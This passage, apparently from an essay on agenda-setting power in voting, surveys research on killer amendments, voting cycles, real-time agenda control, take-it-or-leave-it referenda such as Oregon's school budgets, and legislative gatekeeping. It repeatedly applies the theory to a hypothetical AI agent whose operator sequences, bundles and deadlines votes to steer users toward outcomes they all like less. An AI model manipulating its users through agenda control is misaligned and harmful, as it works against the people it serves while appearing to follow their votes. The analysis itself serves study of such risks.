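1. They used scores that place each member on a map with two dimensions, based on the member's voting record. Single-peaked preferences on one line would rule out a cycle, so Finocchiaro and Jenkins looked for amendments that brought in a second issue, which left 20 cases.
2. For each vote, they drew the line on the map that best separates the members who voted yes from those who voted no. If the lines for the amendment and the final bill are parallel, the same conflict divided the House both times, and the amendment probably just made the bill stronger or weaker. This test, together with a check of how well the map predicted individual votes, left eight cases.
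3. They read reports from the time to see whether the amendment had split the bill's supporters over an issue that voters at home cared about and could easily understand. At most five cases survived, including the Powell amendment.

One of the five dates from 1983. The House added a ban on using federal health-benefit money for abortions, unless the mother's life was in danger, to a bill funding the Treasury, the Postal Service and other parts of government. The lines on the map for the two votes were about 90 degrees apart, compared with about 30 degrees for the Powell amendment. Most Republicans still opposed the bill, liberal Democrats stopped supporting it, and it failed. But Finocchiaro and Jenkins think the sponsor may simply have wanted the abortion rule, without intending to sink the bill.

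Amendments probably caused the defeat of five of the 134 defeated measures, or less than 4%. For most of the five, as with the Powell amendment, nobody voted on the original bill, so we can't be sure it would have passed. A rare exception comes from the nineteenth century, when an amendment about race led to the defeat of a bill to fund the College of William and Mary. The bill returned two months later in its original form, and members had to vote on it without the amendment.

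The count could also be too low. Until the early 1970s, House rules made it hard to get a recorded vote on an amendment, so some killer amendments may be missing from the voting records. And if the managers of a bill expect a killer amendment, they may never bring the bill to a vote. Finocchiaro and Jenkins acknowledge that their method cannot detect such cases.

### Cycles in elections and polls

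Ranked ballots and surveys avoid much of the guesswork, because people state their preferences over all the options. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed studies that had looked for cycles in such data. The studies covered 265 elections and found cycles in 25, or 9.4%. This rate is probably too high for elections in general, because researchers who find a cycle have more reason to publish. Van Deemen considered the question unsettled.

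Cycles seem to be much rarer in large electorates. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a cycle in a poll that asked Danes whom they wanted as prime minister, and he knew of no earlier example in a large electorate. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, examined 253 election polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them, though they had counted one exception in an earlier version of the paper. Either way, an agenda setter would almost never find a cycle among a country's political parties to exploit.

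The groups most likely to share an agent are much smaller than a national electorate. Andrew Myers, who runs a website where people can set up ranked votes, looked at 10,354 non-political polls held there and found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Small groups produce narrow majorities, and one person with an unusual ranking can reverse a majority, as Chloe does. A cycle doesn't always help a setter, though, because a Condorcet winner may beat every option in it.

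Cycles also become more likely as the number of options grows. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each rank three options at random, each has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, of which 12 (5.6%) are cycles. In simulations with 25 voters who rank at random, there is no Condorcet winner in 8.4% of cases with three options, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten. Real people agree with each other more than random voters do, so the true rates should be lower. But a cycle should still be more likely when ten people choose among ten instructions for an agent than when a nation chooses among five parties.

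### How much a setter could have changed

To test directly whether the order of voting can change the result, Bredereck and colleagues used 135 sets of real rankings from Preflib, a public library of preference data. Each set had an odd number of voters, who ranked every option without ties. Of these sets, 56 had three options, 52 had four, and the other 27 had between seven and 242. Preflib also includes rankings of things like films, so not all of the data come from votes that decided something.

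For each set, Bredereck and colleagues counted how many options could win under some order if everybody voted sincerely. They left out the original winner and worked out what share of the remaining options could be made to win. These are the averages:

| Procedure | Three or four options | Five or more options |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | 0% | 3.5% |
| Successive | 15.7% | 8.1% |

Under the amendment procedure, a setter can choose between winners only if there is a top cycle with at least three options. A single such cycle would have raised the average above zero. Because the average was zero, all 108 sets with three or four options must have had a Condorcet winner, and no order of voting could have changed the result.

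The 3.5% for longer lists is harder to interpret because it covers 27 sets. It could come from one set in which nearly every option could win, or from several in which a few could. In the first case, a setter could get nearly any option chosen in that one set but would have no power in the other 26.

Bredereck and colleagues call successful control very rare, but that description fits the amendment procedure better than the successive one. Their 15.7% is a share of options, while a setter wants to know how often they can choose between winners. With three or four options, each extra winner adds 33 to 50 percentage points to the share for that set. An average of 15.7% therefore means that the setter had a choice in at least 16% of the sets, and possibly in as many as 47%. These sets all had a Condorcet winner, so the setter's power came from the procedure and not from a cycle. That power also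 depends on how sincere voters understand a "yes".

Manipulation might be expected in Norway's parliament, which uses the successive procedure. Rasch (1987), in *Manipulation and strategic voting in the Norwegian parliament*, describes how someone can arrange the order of votes to suit their own interests and gives an example, but stresses that empirical analysis can easily miss such manipulation. If the order of votes kept a popular option from passing, the record would show only that members rejected it.

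In later work on the same parliament, Rasch found very few members who had voted against their own preferences and got a better result by doing so. He points out that Norwegian politicians may still act strategically earlier, when they design the agenda. The finding also does not settle whether the voting order was fair. Members might have had no reason to vote tactically, or they might have failed to notice that the order was working against them.

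### Why an agent may be different

All these counts cover only options that somebody had already put on a ballot or in a survey. Parties and bills go through much sorting before that stage, and many of them fit roughly on a line from left to right, where cycles are unlikely. If a party leader or an operator had removed an inconvenient option beforehand, the remaining options could show no cycle. We can learn from these data how much power the order of votes gave, but little about the power to choose the options.

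It also matters whether the setter can add new options. In simulations where 201 voters judge five fixed candidates by distance on two or four scales, cycles appear in at most 2% of cases. McKelvey's theorem shows that with the same kind of voters, cycles are almost guaranteed if the setter can propose any point. The two results are consistent because five scattered points usually include one that beats the other four, even though some point nobody has proposed would beat it. The evidence from elections therefore fits an agent that offers its owners the same few choices every week, but it is a poor guide to an agent that can propose a garden budget of €45 and a stairwell at 18.55 °C, a combination chosen to win the next vote.

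When companies train language models, people already compare large numbers of AI outputs, typically by looking at two answers to the same request and saying which is better. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that the number of possible answers is practically unlimited, while a small group of people judges only a few of the possible pairs. This makes cycles hard to count. Suppose one person judges each of the three pairs formed by three answers, and does so by tossing a coin. Two of the eight possible results are cycles, so a quarter of such trios would appear to contain a cycle even though nobody had a preference. To tell a real cycle from an accidental one, researchers would need many people to judge the same three pairs.

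The usual next step in training hides any cycles. The company fits a model that gives each answer a single score, then trains the AI to favour answers with high scores. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C, so scores can never form a cycle. Halpern and colleagues show that in the simplest version, with every pair compared equally often, the scores rank the answers by how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative.

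In the neighbours' original cycle, each of the three instructions wins one comparison by two votes to one and loses another by the same margin, so people prefer each one half the time and all three get the same score. Training on these scores doesn't change how likely the AI is to choose one instruction over another. If it already leaned towards replacing roofs, it still will. The owners will see three equal scores and not the disagreement behind them, which no majority could settle.

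## Why voters who look ahead may not be protected

In most of the examples so far, the neighbours answered each question as if it were the only one. A foresighted voter ("sophisticated" in the literature) considers where each answer will lead and votes for the one with the better final outcome. Foresight protects voters against some agendas, but much less against a setter who writes each question after seeing the last result.

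### Working backwards from the last vote

At the last vote, voters have no later votes to anticipate, so everyone backs the option they prefer. Once voters know how each possible last vote would end, they can work out what outcome each option in the vote before it would lead to, and so on back to the first vote. Game theorists call this backward induction.

In the neighbours' original cycle, doing nothing beats the patch, the patch beats a replacement, and a replacement beats doing nothing. Suppose they vote first on doing nothing or the patch, and the winner then meets the replacement. Sincere voters end up with the replacement, as before. Voters who look ahead see that doing nothing would lose the second vote and the patch would win it, so the first vote is in effect a choice between the replacement and the patch. Ana votes for the patch, although she would rather do nothing, and the patch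 wins with her vote and Ben's.

The setter can respond by changing the order:

| First vote | Enters last | Sincere voters get | Foresighted voters get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing or patch | Replace | Replace | Patch |
| Patch or replace | Do nothing | Do nothing | Replace |
| Replace or do nothing | Patch | Patch | Do nothing |

All three results are still possible. A setter who wants the new roof would now put "do nothing" last, because the new roof is the option that beats it.

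For longer agendas there is a shortcut, which the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast worked out:

1. Keep the option that enters last.
2. Go backwards through the agenda, and keep an option only if a majority prefers it to every option kept so far.
3. The last option you keep is the one that foresighted voters will choose.

The agenda that made the sincere neighbours overpay by €2,000 for a new roof first set the patch against the cheap roof, then the winner against doing nothing, and then that winner against the expensive roof. Neighbours who look ahead work backwards from the last option, the expensive roof, which stays in contention. Doing nothing drops out because it loses to the expensive roof. The patch stays in because it beats the expensive roof, and the cheap roof drops out because it loses to the patch. These neighbours therefore end up with the patch.

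### What a fixed agenda cannot reach

No other voting order would have led them to choose the expensive roof either, because the cheap roof covers it. Option A covers option B if A beats B in a head-to-head majority vote and every option that beats A also beats B. The cheap roof beats the expensive one, and the patch, the only option that beats the cheap roof, also beats the expensive one. The uncovered set contains the options that no other option covers.

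Miller proved in 1980 that voters who look ahead under the amendment procedure always choose from the uncovered set. This follows from the shortcut, because the winner beats every other option on the kept list, and each dropped option lost to something on that list. The winner therefore beats every rival or beats something that beats that rival. An option that covered the winner would beat both the winner and everything the winner beats, so no option can cover it.

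If every voter prefers A to B, then A covers B, because any majority that prefers a third option to A also prefers it to B. So under a fixed agenda, voters who look ahead will not end up with one option when they all prefer another.

The setter still has a choice when voters look ahead. In *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, Banks (1985) worked out exactly which options can win when the setter may use any order. In one of his examples, six of the nine options are uncovered, and five of those six can win. Banks also proved that at least three options can win whenever there is no Condorcet winner. If there is one, foresighted voters choose it whatever the order.

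The setter can reach fewer outcomes if voting must start with the default. *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1984) shows that a setter who must fix the agenda in advance can get any option that the default does not cover, and no other. If the desired option beats the default, the setter proposes it. Otherwise the setter proposes it first, followed by a threat, which is an option that beats the default but loses to the desired one. Voters accept the first proposal because rejecting it would lead to the threat winning.

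### A setter who proposes in real time

Agents and chairs rarely have to publish all their questions in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter with real-time agenda control. In each round the setter proposes an option, the voters choose between it and the current default, and the winner becomes the next default. Only the last round's winner takes effect. The setter has no vote and cannot make binding promises about later proposals.

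Their main example has four options, which we can think of as maintenance plans for the neighbours' house. Plan z is the default, and the company that operates the agent earns most from plan w.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | w | x | y | z |
| Ana | z | w | x | y |
| Ben | x | y | z | w |
| Chloe | y | z | w | x |

By two votes to one, the neighbours prefer w to x, x to y, y to z, z to x and y to w. All three prefer z to w, so z covers w. With a fixed agenda, the best the operator can get is x, by proposing x first and listing y as the threat.

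Now let the operator choose proposals as it goes. In the last round it will propose its favourite among the plans that beat the default. That turns z into y, y into x, and x into w, and it leaves w alone. Working back from there gives the final result for each default and each number of rounds left:

| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
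| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With three rounds, the operator proposes y, then x, then w. In round one, accepting y ends with w, while rejecting it leaves z in place with two rounds to go, which ends with x. Ana and Chloe prefer w to x, so they accept. In round two, accepting x ends with w, while rejecting it still ends with x, so they accept again. In round three they choose w over x. Ana has voted for y, her last choice, over z, her first, and Chloe has voted to replace y, her favourite, with x, her last choice. Neither made a mistake, because each vote decided whether the final plan would be w or x.

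The default has moved from z to y to x to w, and all three neighbours would rather have kept z. Sincere voters would have followed the same path, so looking ahead didn't help. It can even bring voters to w sooner. If the operator proposes w at the start, sincere voters reject it unanimously, but foresighted voters pass it by two to one because rejecting it would lead to x.

Ana and Chloe could keep z by agreeing to reject every proposal, and both would be better off. But in the last round the operator would offer y, and Chloe would break the agreement because y is her favourite. Ana knows this, so a promise that can't be enforced won't help. Ali and colleagues do not settle how far voters could protect themselves by forming lasting blocs.

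### When a setter has this power

The example works because, for every option except the operator's favourite, there is another that both the operator and a majority prefer. A problem is called manipulable when this is true of the setter. Ali and colleagues proved that when the list of options is finite and nobody ranks two options equally, the setter gets their favourite in every equilibrium, whatever the default, if and only if the problem is manipulable. In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing their own behaviour at any point. The number of rounds needed is at most one less than the number of options.

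A cycle doesn't always let the operator get its first choice. Suppose the operator in the original roof example ranks replacement first, the patch second and doing nothing third. Once the patch is the default, only doing nothing can beat it, and the operator likes that less, so the process stops at the patch. If the operator preferred doing nothing to the patch, it could move from the patch to doing nothing and then to replacement.

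When the condition fails, a setter may do worse without the power to make binding promises. In a variant of the four-option example, the setter can't move on from x, because the setter likes only w better and a majority prefers x to w. A setter committed to proposing w and then y would get w, with y again as the threat. Without that commitment, voters know that the setter would propose x if they rejected w, so the threat fails and the setter ends up with x.

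With real-time control, the amendment and successive procedures give the same result, according to Ali and colleagues.

Short lists may or may not be manipulable, depending on what people want. For settings on numerical scales, it depends mostly on the number of scales. With one scale, a value between the median voter's favourite and the setter's will not change, because a majority blocks any move towards the setter's favourite and the setter never proposes a move towards the median voter's. With two, the setter lacks full control if their favourite lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' favourites. With three or more, the problem is almost always manipulable if people judge options by straight-line distance from their favourite. It is enough that no four favourites, including the setter's, lie in one plane on any three of the scales.

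The earlier example of the agent that looks after the garden and heats the stairwell shows why a third scale helps. Its settings are €300 and 17 °C, or (3, 2). The operator is content with both but wants the neighbours to pay €1,000 a month for its premium service. The neighbours all want to pay nothing, so a vote on the payment alone would fail by three to nil.

The operator therefore puts all three settings in one proposal, which would change them from (3, 2, 0) to (1.7, 2.8, 1), with the payment in hundreds of euros. The new settings mean €170 for the garden, 17.8 °C and €100 for the service. Ana's distance from her favourite falls from 3.61 to 3.42 and Chloe's from 3.00 to 2.74, so both vote yes. Ben's rises from 3.61 to 5.23. The operator's distance falls from 10 to 9.13.

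Ana and Chloe wanted a different mix of garden and heating badly enough to pay for it. Two of the three neighbours always want some change to those settings, and the operator can attach a price each time. With enough rounds, the operator can get as close as it likes to €1,000 a month. The general proof works the same way. The setter finds a small change that a majority wants and that leaves the setter almost as well off, then adjusts it slightly towards the setter's favourite outcome.

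This is why bundling helps a setter. Adding an issue can help even when the default on that issue already suits the setter, because it creates new ways to assemble a majority on the others. Ali and colleagues point out that the setter still wins when the voters' favourite outcomes are close together and the setter's is far away. Under a fixed agenda, by contrast, the most a setter could move the outcome would shrink to zero as the voters' favourites converged.

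### Side benefits

Any decision becomes manipulable if the setter can attach payments or favours to it, unless some voter has a veto. If any voter has something to lose, the setter can take it and share it among the others, who will all prefer the new division.

Suppose the operator and the neighbours share a fund of €10,000, of which the operator holds €1,000 and each neighbour €3,000. The three neighbours vote, and they say yes only if they gain at least a euro. This is one way it can end:

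| Proposals the operator can make | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €3,000 | €3,000 | €3,000 | €1,000 |
| One | €3,001 | €3,001 | €0 | €3,998 |
| Two | €3,002 | €0 | €1 | €6,997 |
| Three | €0 | €1 | €2 | €9,997 |

With three rounds, the operator can propose the bottom row immediately. If the neighbours refuse, two rounds remain and they end up with the row above. Ben and Chloe would each be one euro worse off there than in the bottom row, so they vote yes and give up almost €3,000 each to avoid an outcome that is likely only because the operator can make more proposals.

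In each round, the setter can strip the voters whose support is unnecessary. If *q* of *n* voters must agree, the setter can strip *n* − *q* of them per round and so needs *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. Under simple majority, that is three rounds with either three voters or three thousand. A two-thirds rule also takes three rounds, and a rule requiring eight of nine voters takes nine. Under unanimity, the method fails.

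### Why the setter wants a deadline

This result depends on a last round that everyone can foresee. In the maintenance example, Ana and Chloe accept w because x could otherwise be final. Suppose instead that voting continues until the operator stops proposing changes or loses a vote. Then x can never be final, because the operator would always go on to propose w. With y as the default, accepting x means getting w. Ben and Chloe prefer y to w, so they reject x and y stays. Starting from z, the operator can get y and nothing better.

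Diermeier and Fong (2011), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, showed that a lone setter who can keep reopening a decision has less power than one who cannot. In an example from an earlier version of the article, three members divide ten dollars. By default, the setter gets $3, the second member $3 and the third $4. The setter also votes in this example, so a proposal needs only one other vote to pass. Members accept a proposal unless it makes them worse off. With a single round of voting, the setter proposes $7, $3 and $0, and the second member accepts.

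If the setter is very likely to get another turn, the second member refuses, because a third member with nothing would have no reason to resist a new division of 10, 0 and 0. The second member must therefore protect the third, and the result is 4, 3 and 3. Diermeier and Fong say that voters defend each other's benefits to keep their own bargaining position, and that the setter would gain from being able to rule out reopening the decision.

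Open-ended voting does not guarantee a good result. Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, studied committees that stop only when nobody can or will change the default. In one of their examples, a winning coalition accepts a change that leads to a final outcome worse for all its members than the original default. They also found that when there are several proposers, a member can end up worse off by gaining the right to propose. Both pairs of researchers focus on behaviour that depends on the current default, not on who did what earlier, so their models leave out most of the grudges and loyalties of a real group.

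Ali and colleagues found that a setter does at least as well with several rounds as with a single proposal, but never better with an open-ended process than with a single proposal. A setter without a natural deadline may therefore want to invent one. The deadline doesn't have to be common knowledge from the start, and three rounds' notice is usually enough when the setter can hand out money.

### When the setter does not know what voters want

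The setter in these models knows everybody's preferences. If voters can keep theirs private, they have a reason to reject offers they like in the hope of a better one. Ronald Coase described the same problem for a monopolist selling a durable good. If buyers expect the price to fall, they wait, and the seller has to lower it almost immediately.

*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) examines whether voters can wear a setter down in the same way. In its model, the options lie on one scale, the setter needs one person's approval, and there is no limit on the number of proposals. That person can also stand for the median voter of a group, if the setter learns only whether a proposal passed. In some equilibria the setter starts high and gives in quickly, and the voter gets roughly what they want. In others the setter does about as well as if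 they could commit to a plan of offers in advance.

The second kind relies on what they call leapfrogging. Suppose the default budget is €0, the setter wants €1,000, and the voter's favourite is either €400 or €700. A €400 voter would accept up to €800. A €700 voter would accept €1,000 but would rather pretend to be a €400 voter and get €800. So the setter first offers slightly less than €400. A €400 voter accepts, but a €700 voter waits for €1,000, which is slightly closer to €700. After a refusal, the setter knows the voter's favourite is €700 and can hold out for €1,000. This beats offering €800 to everyone if the setter thinks the chance of a €700 voter is above two thirds. It wouldn't work with prices, because every buyer would take the low first offer.

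A group of voters can find it harder to hide what they know than a single voter does. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, considered voters who each have private evidence about a shared fact, such as how bad the roof is, and who all want to spend more if it is bad. The setter sees how each person voted. Suppose a large budget will pass only if both Ana and Ben support it. If both refuse, the setter concludes that the roof is fine and proposes a smaller budget, which might suit them even if the roof is bad. But if Ana refuses and Ben accepts, their votes cancel out as evidence, and the setter proposes the same budget again. When Ana has seen a bad roof, she expects that Ben has too and will vote yes, so refusing alone would only delay the repair.

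When voters are patient and their evidence is equally good and nearly perfect, the setter can therefore get as much as a setter who had seen the roof. If one voter is far better informed than the rest, that voter's refusal matters, and the group may keep some of the gain. Even then, the setter can get everything if the informed voter prefers the large budget to the small one. Evdokimov calculates the best result a setter can get under certain restrictions on how people vote, and other equilibria leave the voters with more.

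### How well an agent that polls its users fits

An AI agent that polls its users before acting can easily meet the central assumption, because it can write the next question as soon as it has the last answer, and another round takes almost no effort. Whether it is the only setter depends on the rules. If only the agent and its operator can put questions to a vote, they are in the position of the setter in the 2023 theorem. Botto's rule changes don't fit the theorem, because members can draft proposals too, and a system that picks proposers at random wouldn't fit it either.

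The agent's knowledge of what people want is less certain. Repeated polls show which options win, but users who look ahead don't always vote for what they like. Ana votes for y even though she prefers z to y, so an agent that took her vote as her preference would be wrong. An agent that also reads its users' messages, or asks them what they want apart from the vote, could learn much of what the votes don't show.

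The theorem also assumes that nothing takes effect until the last vote. That holds for an agent that asks five questions about the roof and then hires one roofer, but not for Botto's weekly vote, because each week ends in a sale that the next vote cannot undo. Somebody also has to want a particular result, as an operator that earns commission does. An agent whose only goal is to carry out its users' wishes would have no use for the power.

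A last round is often the easiest of the assumptions for an operator to satisfy. A thermostat setting that users can reopen every month looks like the open-ended case, in which they have reason to protect each other. But a booking that must go out by Friday has a deadline, and an agent that needs ten minutes per poll can run far more than three rounds before then. If the operator may also choose the closing date, it can turn an open-ended decision into one with a deadline.

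## How a yes-or-no vote against a bad default favours the proposer

A setter who proposes in real time needs several rounds of voting and, usually, several issues to combine. A setter who asks one yes-or-no question about one number can also get much more than most voters want, if a "no" leads to something bad enough. There is no cycle or order of questions in such a vote, and looking ahead doesn't help the voters because no other vote follows.

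### What a "no" leads to

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) set out the model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. Their typical agenda setter is a school superintendent who proposes next year's budget. Voters can accept it or fall back on a default fixed by law, and nobody else can put a different budget on the ballot. The superintendent always wants to spend more, perhaps because of a sincere belief in the schools' work.

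Suppose the neighbours' agent arranges cleaning for their house. Ana would like to spend €30 a month on it, Ben €50 and Chloe €90. Given two amounts, each prefers the one closer to their own. The operator earns a commission and would like them to spend €100.

Call the default *q*, the proposal *p* and the median voter's favourite *m*, which here is Ben's €50. When *p* is higher than *q*, a voter says yes if their favourite lies above the halfway point between the two, (*p* + *q*)/2. If Ben says yes, so does Chloe, and the proposal passes. If Ben says no, so does Ana, and it fails. Assume that Ben says yes when he is indifferent. The proposal then passes as long as (*p* + *q*)/2 is no higher than *m*, so the most the operator can get is

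*p* = 2*m* − *q*

With a default of €20, the neighbours will approve up to €80. With a default of €0, they will approve €100.

| If the vote fails, they spend | The operator's best move | They end up spending | Distance from Ben's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | Propose €100 | €100 | €50 |
| €20 | Propose €80 | €80 | €30 |
| €40 | Propose €60 | €60 | €10 |
| €50 | Ask nothing | €50 | €0 |
| €70 | Ask nothing | €70 | €20 |

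In the last row, the default already lies between Ben's favourite and the operator's, so it stays the same, as it would with real-time proposals on a single scale. Ana and Ben would both support a cut to €50, but the operator uses gatekeeping to avoid it.

The result in each row is as far from Ben's favourite as the default was, so Ben gains nothing from the vote even though he casts the deciding ballot. He would do better with an operator that wanted only €60, because it would propose €60 even when the default was €0.

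With a default of €0, all three neighbours would rather spend €90 than the €100 they approve, but nobody offers them €90. Romer and Rosenthal show the same effect with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will accept. Yet under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best new bridge would be the same whatever the old one's condition, provided it was worth building at all.

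In the model, voters can also be better off when the setter needs less permission. An operator that may spend €40 without asking faces a default of €40 and can get €60. An operator that must ask for every euro gets €100, which Ana and Ben both like less. Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a 1976 bill in the US Congress that would have required federal programmes to be reviewed from a base of zero every five years to remove waste. They warned that the bill could strengthen agencies whose work nobody was willing to lose.

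Assuming that people judge by distance keeps the arithmetic simple, but none of this depends on it. Every voter has a ceiling, the highest amount they would accept over the default, and with three voters the setter proposes the middle ceiling. With single-peaked preferences, a lower default never lowers anyone's ceiling for an increase, so it never lowers the proposal either. But the middle ceiling may not belong to the median voter. Suppose the default is €0 and Ben hates overspending so much that he would refuse anything above €55. Ana's ceiling is €60, so the operator proposes €60 and wins with the votes of Ana and Chloe.

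### Oregon's school budgets

Testing the model requires many places that hold similar votes but have different defaults, and the defaults must differ for reasons unrelated to what people want now. Otherwise, a town that cares about schools might have both a high default and a high budget, and it would be hard to tell whether one caused the other.

Oregon had such defaults by accident. A school district could spend up to a certain amount each year without asking its voters, but needed their approval in a referendum to spend more. In Romer and Rosenthal's slightly simplified formula, this amount started from a base tied to the district's 1916 spending and grew by 6% a year, reaching about 25 times the base by 1971. A district that had spent little in 1916 therefore still had a low default in 1971, and in many districts the default was zero.

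In *If at First You Don't Succeed* (1982), Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal examined 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. The average first proposal was $957 per pupil. If voters rejected it, the average district would still have $258 from local sources and $229 in state aid. Ladha and colleagues estimated how the proposals varied with this default, allowing for income, the tax cost to a typical household and the number of pupils per family.

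They found a threshold at about $211 per pupil, which they interpret as the least a district needed to keep its schools open. Districts with a default just below it proposed 14.3% more than districts just above it. That estimate is fairly rough, with a standard error compatible with anything from about 4% to 25%. Above the threshold, proposals rose by nearly 2% for every 10% increase in the default, whereas the simple model predicts a fall. Romer and Rosenthal had already shown that, when turnout is uncertain, proposals could rise or fall as the default increases. Still, the Oregon data fit a setter who benefits from the fear of closed schools better than they fit the straight line 2*m* − *q*.

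Voters judged proposals against the default they had in mind. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters acted as if about 97% of the state aid did not exist. This added roughly 30% to proposed spending, because each dollar of aid went on top of what voters thought they were approving. It also made a "no" vote look more dangerous than it was, since nearly every district would have been above the threshold if voters had counted the aid.

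A superintendent who knew everyone's preferences would ask for the highest budget that could pass and win with just over half the vote. The typical yes vote in a first referendum was 53.5%, but it varied widely, and 42 of the 111 districts lost. Asking for $50 per pupil too much would cut a typical yes vote to an estimated 44.6%.

After a defeat, a district could hold another referendum, but voters who held out for a better offer would have gained little. Of the 42 districts that lost, 16 asked for the same amount again and three asked for slightly more. Only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. The average proposal fell from $985 to $973, yet 25 of the 42 districts won on the second attempt, 13 on the third and the last four on the fourth. Ladha and colleagues suggest that a first defeat made closure more of a threat, which brought more supporters to the polls and changed some minds.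 In some districts the number of "no" votes fell even though turnout rose substantially. Closure was rare, but some Oregon districts had shut their schools for months after voters refused a budget.

The state later changed the default. From 1987 to 1990, a district that lost its referendum could spend at least as many dollars as it had the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. This is better evidence than a comparison between districts, because the same districts voted under both rules. But the rule changed everywhere at once, so anything else that changed in Oregon in those years could have contributed.

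The size of the district also seems to matter. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 school districts in New York in 1975–76. Large districts behaved more like the budget-maximising setter, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, on Oregon from 1981 to 1986, likewise reports that large districts used low defaults and the implied threat of closure to get more than voters wanted. If small districts differ because a small group can put pressure on whoever drafts the question, a handful of people who share an agent might benefit in the same way. The pattern would be less reassuring if it arises because superintendents in small districts live among their voters, since the company that operates an agent does not live among its users.

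### Keeping bills from a vote

Gatekeeping is harder to study than inflated proposals because a vote that never happens leaves no record. Most of the evidence comes from American legislatures, where leaders of the majority party can often decide which bills the whole chamber votes on.

The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins compare a majority party to a cartel that controls the agenda on behalf of its members. In terms of the cleaning example, suppose the chamber's median member is at 50, the majority party's median member is at 100 and the existing law is at 70. The chamber would vote to move the law to 50, and most of the majority party would lose. The party's leaders can prevent this by not calling a vote.

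Researchers use roll rates to judge how well party leaders control which bills reach a vote. A bill "rolls" a party when it passes although most of the party's members vote against it. *An Assessment of State-Legislative Research* (Hamm 2019) gives the usual definition of the roll rate as the number of rolls divided by the number of votes. If leaders are good gatekeepers, the majority party's rate should be close to zero, but Shor and Kistner describe high rates as common in state legislatures. In Texas, where Republicans have held both chambers for more than two decades, Shor and Kistner count majority-party rolls in about one in 20 floor votes.

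But a low rate doesn't prove that anybody is keeping bills back. Suppose 101 members are arranged from left to right, with the 60 furthest left in one party and the other 41 in a second. They ignore their parties when they vote, and each bill divides them at one of the 100 points between neighbouring members. A bill that moves the law to the right passes and rolls the larger party at 20 of those points, while a bill that moves it to the left passes and rolls the smaller party at 30. If bills go in both directions equally often and every dividing point is equally likely, the smaller party is rolled one and a half times as often as the larger one, even though no leader has blocked anything.

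Krehbiel (2007) developed this objection in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature*, using a model in which members vote on their preferences, with some randomness. He concluded that roll rates overstate parties' influence, especially the majority's, and found that data from the US House were consistent with his nonpartisan model. Separating the two explanations requires a case where the rules change but members' preferences stay roughly the same.

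### Colorado and California

Until Colorado changed its rules in 1988, a committee chair could let a bill die without a vote (a pocket veto). A bill that survived its committee still had to get past the Rules Committee, which Republican leaders used to stop bills that moderate Republicans and the Democratic minority wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Let the majority rule* (2010). Parties could also hold binding caucuses, which committed their members' votes in advance.

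The reform was called GAVEL, for "Give a Vote to Every Legislator". A legislator first tried to get the legislature to put it on the ballot, but Republicans refused (Colorado Public Radio, *Want A Congress That Gets It Done?*, 2019). A coalition of 23 groups then put it on the ballot as a citizens' initiative, and 72% of voters approved it. According to SNAC's *GAVEL (Amendment)*, the reform required a hearing and a committee vote on every live bill, sent bills directly from committee to the floor, and banned binding caucuses.

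*Party Power or Preferences?* (Cox, Kousser and McCubbins, 2010) treats the change as a quasi-experiment, comparing votes in the Colorado House with and without the leaders' old powers. According to Hamm's summary, after GAVEL bills passed more often despite opposition from most of the Republican majority, and legislation moved further left. Because Republicans held the majority, this shift brought policy closer to the middle of the chamber, as the model predicts when a gatekeeper loses control.

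The leaders had not chosen the new rules, so their plans can't explain when the rules changed. But the same election that approved GAVEL also chose a new House, and the ban on binding caucuses weakened party discipline as well as control of the agenda. With only one change in one state, researchers can't separate these effects.

The effect also seems to have been modest. According to the anonymous reading notes in Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins*, the minority did badly both with and without the leaders' agenda powers. The notes' conclusion that persuasion by leaders must matter even more than their formal powers doesn't follow, because a larger party would also win most votes in Krehbiel's model, without any persuasion.

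Cox and colleagues used California to make a comparison within a single legislature. Any bill that would cost the state at least $150,000 a year went into the "Suspense File" of the Appropriations Committee, while cheaper bills skipped this stage. As Kousser (2010) explains in *What Democrats Must Give Up to Restore True Majority Rule*, the majority party's leaders met on the eve of the hearing and decided which of a hundred or more bills would get a vote. The rest died without one. Committee members who resisted risked their seats, and two senators lost theirs in 2005 and two more in 2007.

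The Democratic leaders had most reason to stop bills that moderate Democrats and Republicans would pass together. Of the bills that reached the floor in the Assembly's 1993–94 session, such coalitions passed 8% of those from the Suspense File (eight bills) and 14% of the cheaper ones (84 bills). At the higher rate, about six more bills from the file would have passed this way, so few that chance could explain some of the gap. Expensive bills might also attract different coalitions, but Cox and colleagues got similar results when they compared bills from the same committees with the same kinds of cost.

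### Other evidence on gatekeepers

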